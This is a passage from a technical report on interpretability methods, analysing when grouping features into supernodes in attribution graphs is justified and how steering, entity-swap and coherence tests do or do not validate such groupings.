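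Some loops summarise real interactions, such as the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features in a per-layer graph. But readers can distinguish such a loop from the *a*, *b*, *c* case only by checking the detailed graph.

### When merging is harmless

In most of these examples, the diagram goes wrong because members of one group affect other groups differently. This suggests a condition for safe merging, which we can state with three matrices:

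- **A** is the feature graph, with one row per target and one column per source.
- **P** records the groups. It has one row per group and one column per feature, with a 1 where the feature belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere.
- **Q** is the grouped graph, with one row per target group and one column per source group.

The product PA gives the total effect of each feature on each group. The product QP gives each feature the effects that the diagram shows for its group. The two agree when every member of a source group has the same total effect on each target group:

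PA = QP

If this holds for single edges, it also holds for paths. The entries of A² are the strengths of all paths with two edges, and

PA² = (PA)A = (QP)A = Q(PA) = Q(QP) = Q²P

Repeating the argument gives PAⁿ = QⁿP for paths with any number of edges. Adding up all the lengths gives

P(A + A² + A³ + …) = (Q + Q² + Q³ + …)P

The left side is the true influence of each feature on each group, and the right side is the influence we would calculate from the diagram.

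The individual edges don't have to match. In this example, two source features affect two target features differently but have the same total:

| Source | Effect on t₁ | Effect on t₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| s₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If t₁ and t₂ each have an effect of 0.5 on the output, then s₁ and s₂ both have an effect of 0.3, which matches the diagram's 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But if the effect of t₂ is only 0.1, the true effects are 0.26 for s₁ and 0.14 for s₂, while the diagram gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for both. The source group still meets the condition, but the target group now fails it.

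Mathematicians call this property lumpability. The standard version concerns Markov chains, which move between states with fixed probabilities. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) credits the condition to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem that a chain is lumpable if, for every pair of groups, each state in the first group has the same probability of moving into the second. In that paper's example, "rain" and "snow" can be combined into "bad weather" because swapping them leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

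*Survival Dynamical Systems for the Population-level Analysis of Epidemics* (2019) defines lumpability for linear systems in general, not only those that describe probabilities, and *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) treats the matrix equation as an example of a general result about reducing linear operators. An attribution graph is also linear once its attention patterns and active features are fixed. However, applying lumpability to supernodes is this report's own analysis, not an established result from interpretability research.

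### What the condition implies for supernodes

The published edge formula requires the corresponding condition on inputs. It averages over target features, so the average is exact when every member of a target group gets the same share of its input from each source group. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) calls the condition "ordinary" lumpability when outgoing totals are equal and "exact" lumpability when incoming totals are equal. The "US state" group fails both conditions because "Texas" and "Illinois" promote different answers and get their input from different cities.

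Both versions are much stricter than the rule that a supernode's members should affect downstream nodes with the same sign. The three "Digital" features satisfy the sign rule, but PA = QP also requires their effects to have equal totals.

The condition also rules out loops, so a loop in the diagram proves that the merger isn't exact. Suppose two supernodes met the condition and had edges in both directions. Every member of each would have to affect some member of the other, so we could follow these edges forever. That is impossible when every edge between features leads to a later layer.

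The same argument conflicts with a preference of Ameisen and colleagues, who generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other. The last member of a group can't promote any other member, so if all members must have equal effects on their own group, those effects must all be zero. Taken literally, this condition would forbid merging the chain of seven Copenhagen features.

A more lenient version solves this by including paths that first pass through other members of the same group. Suppose each of the seven Copenhagen features passes the signal to the next at full strength, and the last one drives "Denmark". Then all seven have the same total effect on it, so merging them is harmless.

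But the lenient version also allows "Dallas" and "Texas" to be merged, because with weights of 1, each has a total effect of 1 on "say Austin". This merger removes the step we care about, whereas the earlier one removed redundant copies. Lumpability can show that a diagram gives the right amount of influence between groups, but a researcher still has to decide which steps need their own nodes.

A grouping can also satisfy the condition while hiding effects that cancel. Suppose every member of a source group adds 0.5 to one target feature and subtracts 0.5 from another, and both targets are in the same group. Each source feature's total effect on the target group is zero, so the condition holds, but the diagram shows no edge between two strongly connected groups. Massidda and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that no effects cancel. This assumption is risky for attribution graphs, where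 inhibition is common.

Exact mergers are probably rare in practice. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* notes that merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys the Markov property. Searching for a grouping that meets the condition isn't realistic either, because the number of possible groupings grows too quickly, as *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* points out. It is much easier to check a grouping that a researcher has already chosen. If E = PA − QP is the error for single edges, the error for two-edge paths is

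PA² − Q²P = QE + EA

Small differences between a supernode's members therefore cause small errors over short paths with moderate edge weights, but the errors can accumulate over longer paths. The calculation describes only the graph for one prompt. It doesn't cover steering that switches features on or off, because the graph is linear only while the set of active features stays the same.

### The "Michael Jordan" supernode

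Ameisen and colleagues deliberately put several kinds of features in their "Michael Jordan" supernode, including polysemantic features and features for other celebrities. They explain that a complex set of mechanisms seems to contribute information about Jordan at the word "Jordan".

They claim that the small model reaches "basketball" along two parallel paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts from the name "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball. Steering supported this, since suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small one on the other supernode.

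This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, and that claim doesn't depend much on which features are in the name group. But the experiment doesn't show that every feature in the group carries information about Jordan. A feature for other celebrities might promote a different sport or famous people in general, and the diagram would then wrongly attribute its effects to Jordan.

The group would also be a poor basis for explaining how the model recognises the name. It combines features for "Michael" with a layer 1 feature that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan". Any step from the first name to the person happens inside the supernode, so the diagram can't show it.

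### "Harmful request" and other broad groups

The annotators who made the mixed group for Jordan knew what they were combining. A broad group is riskier when nobody has noticed the differences inside it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "unknown entity", "harmful request" and "notions of largeness" contain such unnoticed differences. They are extrapolating from addition, where they could check the features much more completely.

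There is some evidence that Haiku's "harmful requests" features get input from features for specific categories of harm. A supernode that contained both kinds of feature would hide the step in which the model combines specific harms into a general category.

Over-grouping could also create a false path. Suppose that features for weapons lead to a refusal, while features for medical risks lead to an answer with a warning. A single "harmful request" supernode would make each category seem to cause both responses. A developer who relied on that diagram might expect that intervening on the medical features would affect refusals about weapons.

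In Haiku, features for known entities suppress features for "can't answer". If features for unknown entities have the opposite effect, the two effects could cancel in a broad "entity" group, leaving almost no edge from the group to "can't answer".

### Arithmetic labels that miss the mechanism

Patel and colleagues tested whether their language-model annotator could recover the known parallel paths for addition, one for exact digits and one for approximate size. They ran the annotator on about 200 addition prompts with two- and three-digit numbers, then had a language model classify the names of the resulting supernodes:

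| Type of name | Supernodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surface tokens, such as particular digits | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Other | 103 | 5% |

The two graphs, for "114+405=" and "60+90=", have groups with names such as "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". None of the groups represents carrying, approximate size or looking up a sum. Some names are too narrow and others too vague to describe what the features contribute to the calculation.

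The groups still did well on the coherence test that Patel and colleagues also gave to hand-made groups. On 20 of the graphs, a language model picked the right feature out of ten 87% of the time. A group can score well even if it mixes features from different paths. For example, features for a sum near 92 and for a sum ending in 5 belong to different paths, but both fit the description "say a number". Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

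The classification covers only the groups' names, so a vaguely named group could still contain the right features. The comparison with Haiku is also imperfect because Haiku produces "95" as a single token, whereas Gemma's answers in the two examples are "5" and "1", the first digits of 519 and 150. Gemma may not need the exact last digit at that point, so the graph could lack a path for it. Gemma should still need the approximate size of the answer, but the annotator found no group for that either.

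The pipeline may have gone wrong before the grouping step, when it described the features. Its descriptions rely on a few text examples, and such examples also misled the human researchers who first labelled the 6-and-9 feature. If the descriptions leave out the difference between two features, a grouping step that uses only the descriptions can't recover it. Patel and colleagues think their general approach could still work with better descriptions and instructions.

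### What too little grouping hides

Merging as few features as possible to avoid these errors can also produce a false account. Suppose a target feature gets 6% of its input from each of six features that promote the letter "D", and 10% from one unrelated feature. The unrelated feature ranks first when the inputs are listed separately, and it is the only one of the seven still visible if the interface hides edges below 8%. Grouping the six "D" features gives a single edge of 36%, which shows that together they have the larger influence.

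Steering has the same problem. Suppressing one of the six removes only 6% of the input, which may be too little to change the answer. A researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that none matters, even though suppressing all six would have a large effect. For a similar reason, the weak effect of suppressing the single-feature group "say _A" in the acronym graph is poor evidence that the model relies less on the second letter than on the first.

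Under-grouping also makes prompts hard to compare. Haiku's "during" features are narrow, so comparing them individually across prompts would suggest that the model uses no common mechanism. Grouping them into a "say during" supernode in each graph would show their shared role.

Features can promote the same word without sharing the rest of their mechanism. Two narrow features might both promote "during", one when the text describes a war and the other when it describes a medical procedure. Grouping them supports the claim that the model has several ways to promote "during", but not that it relies on the same cues each time.

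Too little grouping is usually easier to correct than too much, because a reader can merge two visible nodes but can't split a supernode without going back to the detailed graph. Patel and colleagues therefore tell annotators to prefer two narrow groups to one vague one at first, since a later step can merge them. On the fifteen *circuit-tracer* graphs, that later step reduced the average number of supernodes from 11.1 to 8.3. It also discarded some features, reducing the number of grouped features from 250 to 208.

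## Testing whether a grouping is justified

Researchers usually test a supernode by steering all its members at once and checking whether the rest of the model responds as the diagram predicts. If it does, the result supports the mechanism in the diagram, but it is much weaker evidence for the grouping.

### How constrained patching works

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding the steering change at each of them while the model runs risks counting the same effect twice. If the MLP at layer 3 responds to what layer 2 wrote, changing layer 2's output already changes layer 3's, and the researcher would be adding a second change to layer 3.

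Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and a steering factor M.
3. At each layer in the range, add (M − 1) × a × d to the MLP output for every member of the supernode. Here a is the member's original activation and d is its decoder vector for that layer.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, keep the attention patterns frozen, and let the later layers run.
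5. Measure the total activation of each later supernode as a fraction of its original value, and the change in the output.

MLP outputs inside the range are fixed, so a feature there that responds to the change can't pass its response on. The measured effect therefore depends on the range. For example, the "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before the range reached layer 13, and to shrink as the range extended further.

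They also describe iterative patching, which captures these responses by recalculating the features inside the range. But errors build up because it has to encode and decode the features repeatedly.

### Why success says little about the group

In the acronym experiment, suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial, as the diagram predicted. Ameisen and colleagues still call their validation "very coarse", and most of their reasons apply even more strongly to the grouping.

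Researchers usually test a supernode by steering all its members together. Suppose a "Texas" group has five features that promote "say Austin" and a sixth that does nothing. Steering all six has the same effect as steering the five, so a successful experiment doesn't establish that the sixth belongs in the group.

These tests also mostly check the direction of an effect, not its size. If a diagram's arrows were guesses and each effect was equally likely to be positive or negative, the diagram would still have a one in eight chance of getting three directions right. The real chance is probably higher, because suppressing a large group tends to weaken many things at once.

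The choice of layers also makes a successful result more likely. For each supernode, the researchers try several layer ranges and report the one that suppresses the output most. Success at that range doesn't test the graph's predictions for the others.

When attention is frozen, steering is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. Researchers have already calculated that edge as a linear effect, so reversing the source has to lower the target's input. If the steering range ends at the layer where the target reads, the result is certain. Steering is informative about effects further along. If A excites B and B excites C, the calculated edge already predicts that suppressing A will lower B, so the experiment tests whether C falls as well.

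An effect that looks indirect can be partly direct. Suppressing "Digital" lowered "say DA_", apparently through "say D_", but "Digital" also has direct edges to "say DA_", so some of the drop was bound to happen even without that path.

In a finer test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, on 20 prompts and measured the effects on downstream features. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The comparison used absolute values, so it didn't check whether the estimates had the right sign. The result supports the edges between individual features, but the experiment didn't test any grouping.

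### Group size and steering strength

Steering every group with the same factor doesn't give every group the same push. The "say D_" supernode has six features and "say _A" has one. A factor of M changes a feature's activation by (M − 1) × a, so −1 changes it by −2a and −5 by −6a. If all seven features had the same activation and the same effect on their targets, the total changes would be:

| Group | Features | Factor | Total change |
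|---|---|---|---|
| "say D_" | 6 | −1 | −12a |
| "say _A" | 1 | −1 | −2a |
| "say _A" | 1 | −5 | −6a |

On these assumptions, steering the single feature at −5 still produces only half the total change that steering the six at −1 does. This helps explain why "say _A" needed the larger factor, although it also acts on the output less directly.

Adding features that push in the same direction makes a supernode look more important at any given intervention factor, even if some of those features have a different role. A researcher who keeps whichever version of a group has the strongest effect will therefore tend to make groups too large.

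### Swapping one entity for another

A more demanding test is whether swapping entities between supernodes produces a particular new answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026) run this test in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, the retitled revision of their probe-prompting paper. Gemma normally answers "Indianapolis" when asked for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. They suppress supernodes from the Indiana graph with a factor of −2, amplify the matching supernodes from a Minnesota graph with a factor of 20, and check whether Gemma names Saint Paul. They don't freeze attention, so a success can't be guaranteed by freezing it.

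Each entity has three kinds of supernode. For a state capital, these are the city in the prompt, the state and the capital. The researchers try all seven combinations of the three and, if a swap fails, search for a better amplification factor. They then compare the results with two controls:

- **Random sets** have the same number of features in each layer as the real groups, but come from outside every supernode related to the concepts. Each swap gets three random sets.
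- **Top-influence sets** take the features with the most influence on the output, adding them in order until they match the total influence of the real groups.

The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer:

| Subject | Pairs | Supernodes | Random sets | Top-influence sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
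| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes clearly outperform the random and top-influence sets on the first three subjects. They had more attempts, with seven combinations to the random sets' three draws, while the top-influence sets had only the search for a better factor. But amplifying the state and capital groups every time, instead of choosing the best combination for each pair, still worked for 43.6% of the pairs of states.

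The 0.7% for random sets is probably too low. An appendix gives 4.6% for single random sets before the search, and taking the best of several attempts can't reduce the success rate if the scoring stays the same. Even if the three sets always succeeded on different pairs, though, their combined success rate would be only about 14%.

The evidence is weak for paintings. The top-influence test covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and on those the supernodes succeeded 16.1% of the time against 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Birardi and Paulo suggest several reasons. The answer is a painter's first name, such as "Claude", which has many meanings unrelated to painting. The groups for the painter and the first name overlap. The painting graphs also have the highest share of error nodes, 17%, so any grouping misses more of the computation.

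### Suppressing an answer is easy

The same experiments show why it isn't enough for suppression to remove the original answer. With all three kinds of supernode and the default factors, the interventions removed it this often:

| Subject | Supernodes | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

On three of the four subjects, random features removed the answer more often than the supernodes did. Birardi and Paulo explain that almost any large disturbance can break a computation, but only features that carry information about a specific answer can produce it.

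These interventions were large, so a random set of four or five features would probably do less damage. Still, a suppression experiment is much more convincing with a random control of the same size. Amplification can also test a grouping. When Patel and colleagues doubled the activations in their groups for the intermediate state or country, the correct answer became more likely, even on prompts that Gemma had got wrong. This increase is better evidence for the labels than the drop from setting the same groups to zero.

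### Human and automated groups on the Dallas graph

The Dallas graph has human-made supernodes, so Birardi and Paulo could compare them with their own. They tried to redirect prompts about the other 49 states to "Austin". The features they suppressed always came from automated groups, and only the features they amplified varied:

| Amplified features | States redirected to "Austin" | Average number amplified |
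|---|---|---|
| Automated supernodes | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human supernodes | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Human features, labels shuffled | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The last row, which the main text calls a random control, uses the same 22 features as the human version but assigns them to the wrong supernodes, according to the appendix. Its failure shows that it matters which features go under "Texas" or "Austin". But if the researchers used only one shuffle, the 49 failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 49. A complete shuffle is also a much bigger error than misplacing one or two features.

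In the top two rows, the automated method amplified about 24 times as many features as the human one and did about equally well. Two groupings with very different boundaries passed, so passing the test doesn't establish which boundaries are right. The extra 90 or so features might belong to the same concepts, or they might interfere too little to prevent the swap.

The result for the most influential features depends on whether the supernode labels are used. In an earlier run, the researchers used the labels with these sets and tried the same combinations of city, state and capital. The top 200 features then redirected 82% of the states, as many as the automated supernodes. Without the labels, they redirected 2%. Birardi and Paulo consider 2% the fair figure, because a ranking by influence contains no labels. But the comparison suggests that much of the supernodes' advantage comes from knowing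 which features to leave out.

Tests on other subjects gave similar results. For prompts that ask for the author of a book featuring a character, amplifying the "book" and "author" groups worked for 66.7% of pairs at the default factor. Also amplifying the "character" group cut this to 5.6%. This is good evidence against merging the character with the book and author, but it isn't evidence for or against the boundaries inside each group.

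Some failed swaps also suggest what a group represents. When the researchers tried to replace Windows with Oculus using only the "company" groups, Gemma produced the product name "Rift" instead of the founder's name, "Palmer". In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, it named the city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. The researchers suspect that the Oculus group represents products and the Kansas group represents cities in Kansas generally. A test that only suppressed these groups would probably have missed both problems.

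### Detection scores can reward broad groups

Patel and colleagues test groups without steering. They gave their automated groups the same coherence test as the hand-made ones, in which a language model picks a supernode's one member from ten features. A second test asks the model to find the five texts, out of ten, that activate a member. These are the averages for the fifteen human-annotated graphs:

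| Grouping | Features per group | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, top 200 features | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The full pipeline beats the human annotators by 27 percentage points on features, although its groups are more than five times as large. The gap was similar with two other language models as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result doesn't depend on one judge.

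However, a group's score may depend on the wrong answers, which come from the features that the annotator left ungrouped. A human who groups 34 of about 585 features leaves out many relevant ones, and these make difficult wrong answers. The full pipeline groups about 208, so the ungrouped features should include fewer that resemble a group's members. The same group could score higher just because the pipeline had put similar features in other groups.

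The scores fit this explanation. Between the top 200 features and the full set, the feature score rises by 11.5 points and the text score by only 1.5. If the groups had become much more coherent, we might expect the text score to rise more. This explanation can't account for the whole gap between the pipeline and the human annotators, because the pipeline also beats them when it groups only the top 50 features. But the pipeline starts with an advantage, because it forms its groups from written descriptions of the features and the test uses the same kind of description.

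The test also never requires the judge to tell one supernode from another. Suppose we merged "Texas" and "say Austin" into a group described as "Texas and its capital". The ungrouped features would stay the same, and a member of either original group would still stand out from them. The merger could hide the step we care about without lowering the score.

Broad or overlapping groups would find the test harder to pass if some of the wrong answers came from other supernodes in the same graph. For example, a judge would have to distinguish "Texas" from "say Texas", not just from punctuation. But if two groups have been merged, neither can supply wrong answers for the other, so the researcher would also need to test whether the judge can tell the original groups apart.

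### Splitting a group and steering the parts

Steering the parts of a supernode separately would test for over-grouping more directly. The following is a proposal, not an established procedure:

1. Split the group along a difference that could matter to the claim, such as layer, token position or the contexts in which the features fire.
2. Fix the layer range and steering factor before looking at the results.
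3. Steer each part separately and measure the change in every downstream supernode and in the output.
4. Compare the patterns of change, ignoring their overall size.
5. Repeat this with random splits of the same group into parts of the same sizes.

Suppose suppressing the first part, A, lowers "say Austin" by 40% and "say a capital" by 10%. The second part, B, could then give either of these results:

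| Result for B | "say Austin" | "say a capital" | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern, weaker | −20% | −5% | 1.00 |
| Different pattern | −5% | −30% | 0.40 |

In the first case, the two parts have the same function and B is only weaker, perhaps because it has fewer features. In the second, their functions differ. If the effects are additive, suppressing the whole group lowers the two targets by 45% and 40%, which would seem to confirm that one unit drives both targets.

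The random splits show how much difference to expect from ordinary variation between features. A researcher could try all ten ways of dividing a group of six into halves, but there are more than 33 million ways to divide a group of 26 into two parts, so the researcher has to choose a split based on a specific doubt about the group.

A test that compares the effects of suppressing each part of a group should also measure the effect on the other part. Otherwise, it would miss groups that merge successive steps. For example, suppressing "Dallas" features should weaken "Texas" features, but suppressing "Texas" features can't weaken earlier "Dallas" features. The two might look interchangeable if the test only measured "say Austin", since suppressing either could lower it. With constrained patching, the patched range has to end before the layers where the later part writes, or that part's response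 can't propagate.

A one-way effect between parts of a group isn't enough to show that they are separate steps, because a chain of redundant "Copenhagen" features also has one-way effects. A second prompt can help tell these cases apart. For example, the question about Houston should activate the "Texas" features without the "Dallas" ones, whereas redundant copies of one feature should mostly be active on the same prompts.

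Steering each part separately can also miss a real contribution, because if either part can produce the effect alone, suppressing one may change little. The researcher therefore needs to steer the whole group as well. *ADAG* is designed to keep features with opposing effects on the output out of the same cluster, but in the split test the researcher would also check for opposing effects on intermediate groups.

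Earlier experiments have already carried out parts of this test. Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature separately, though their aim was to see how its effect on "DAG" changed with the layer range. They also recorded how switching off each feature affected the others on 20 prompts, which provides most of the data a split test needs. Birardi and Paulo steered different combinations of supernodes, but compared their effects on the answer, not on every group in between.

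### Repeating the claim with other groupings

A split test checks one supernode at a time. To check the whole diagram, a researcher can retest its claim with other reasonable groupings, such as a second annotator's, an automated method's, or finer and coarser versions of the original. The 49-state comparison does this for one claim. Features labelled as Dallas, Texas and Austin can redirect Gemma to "Austin" whether a person or a program chose them, so that claim doesn't depend much on the exact boundaries of the supernodes.

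A claim about the order of steps needs its own check. If a researcher's diagram places "Texas" between "Dallas" and "say Austin", but a program merges "Dallas" and "Texas" into one group, the researcher should split that group and compare how its parts behave. If they behave differently, merging them hid a step. If they behave alike on several prompts, the model may not use the distinction shown in the diagram.

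Researchers should choose alternative groupings carefully, because a coarse enough grouping can hide any mechanism. Putting every feature in one supernode would remove the Texas step, but we would learn nothing about Gemma. Researchers can reasonably require each alternative to keep features with opposing effects apart and to contain no group that has already failed a split test. They should then report every grouping they tried, including those in which the claim failed.
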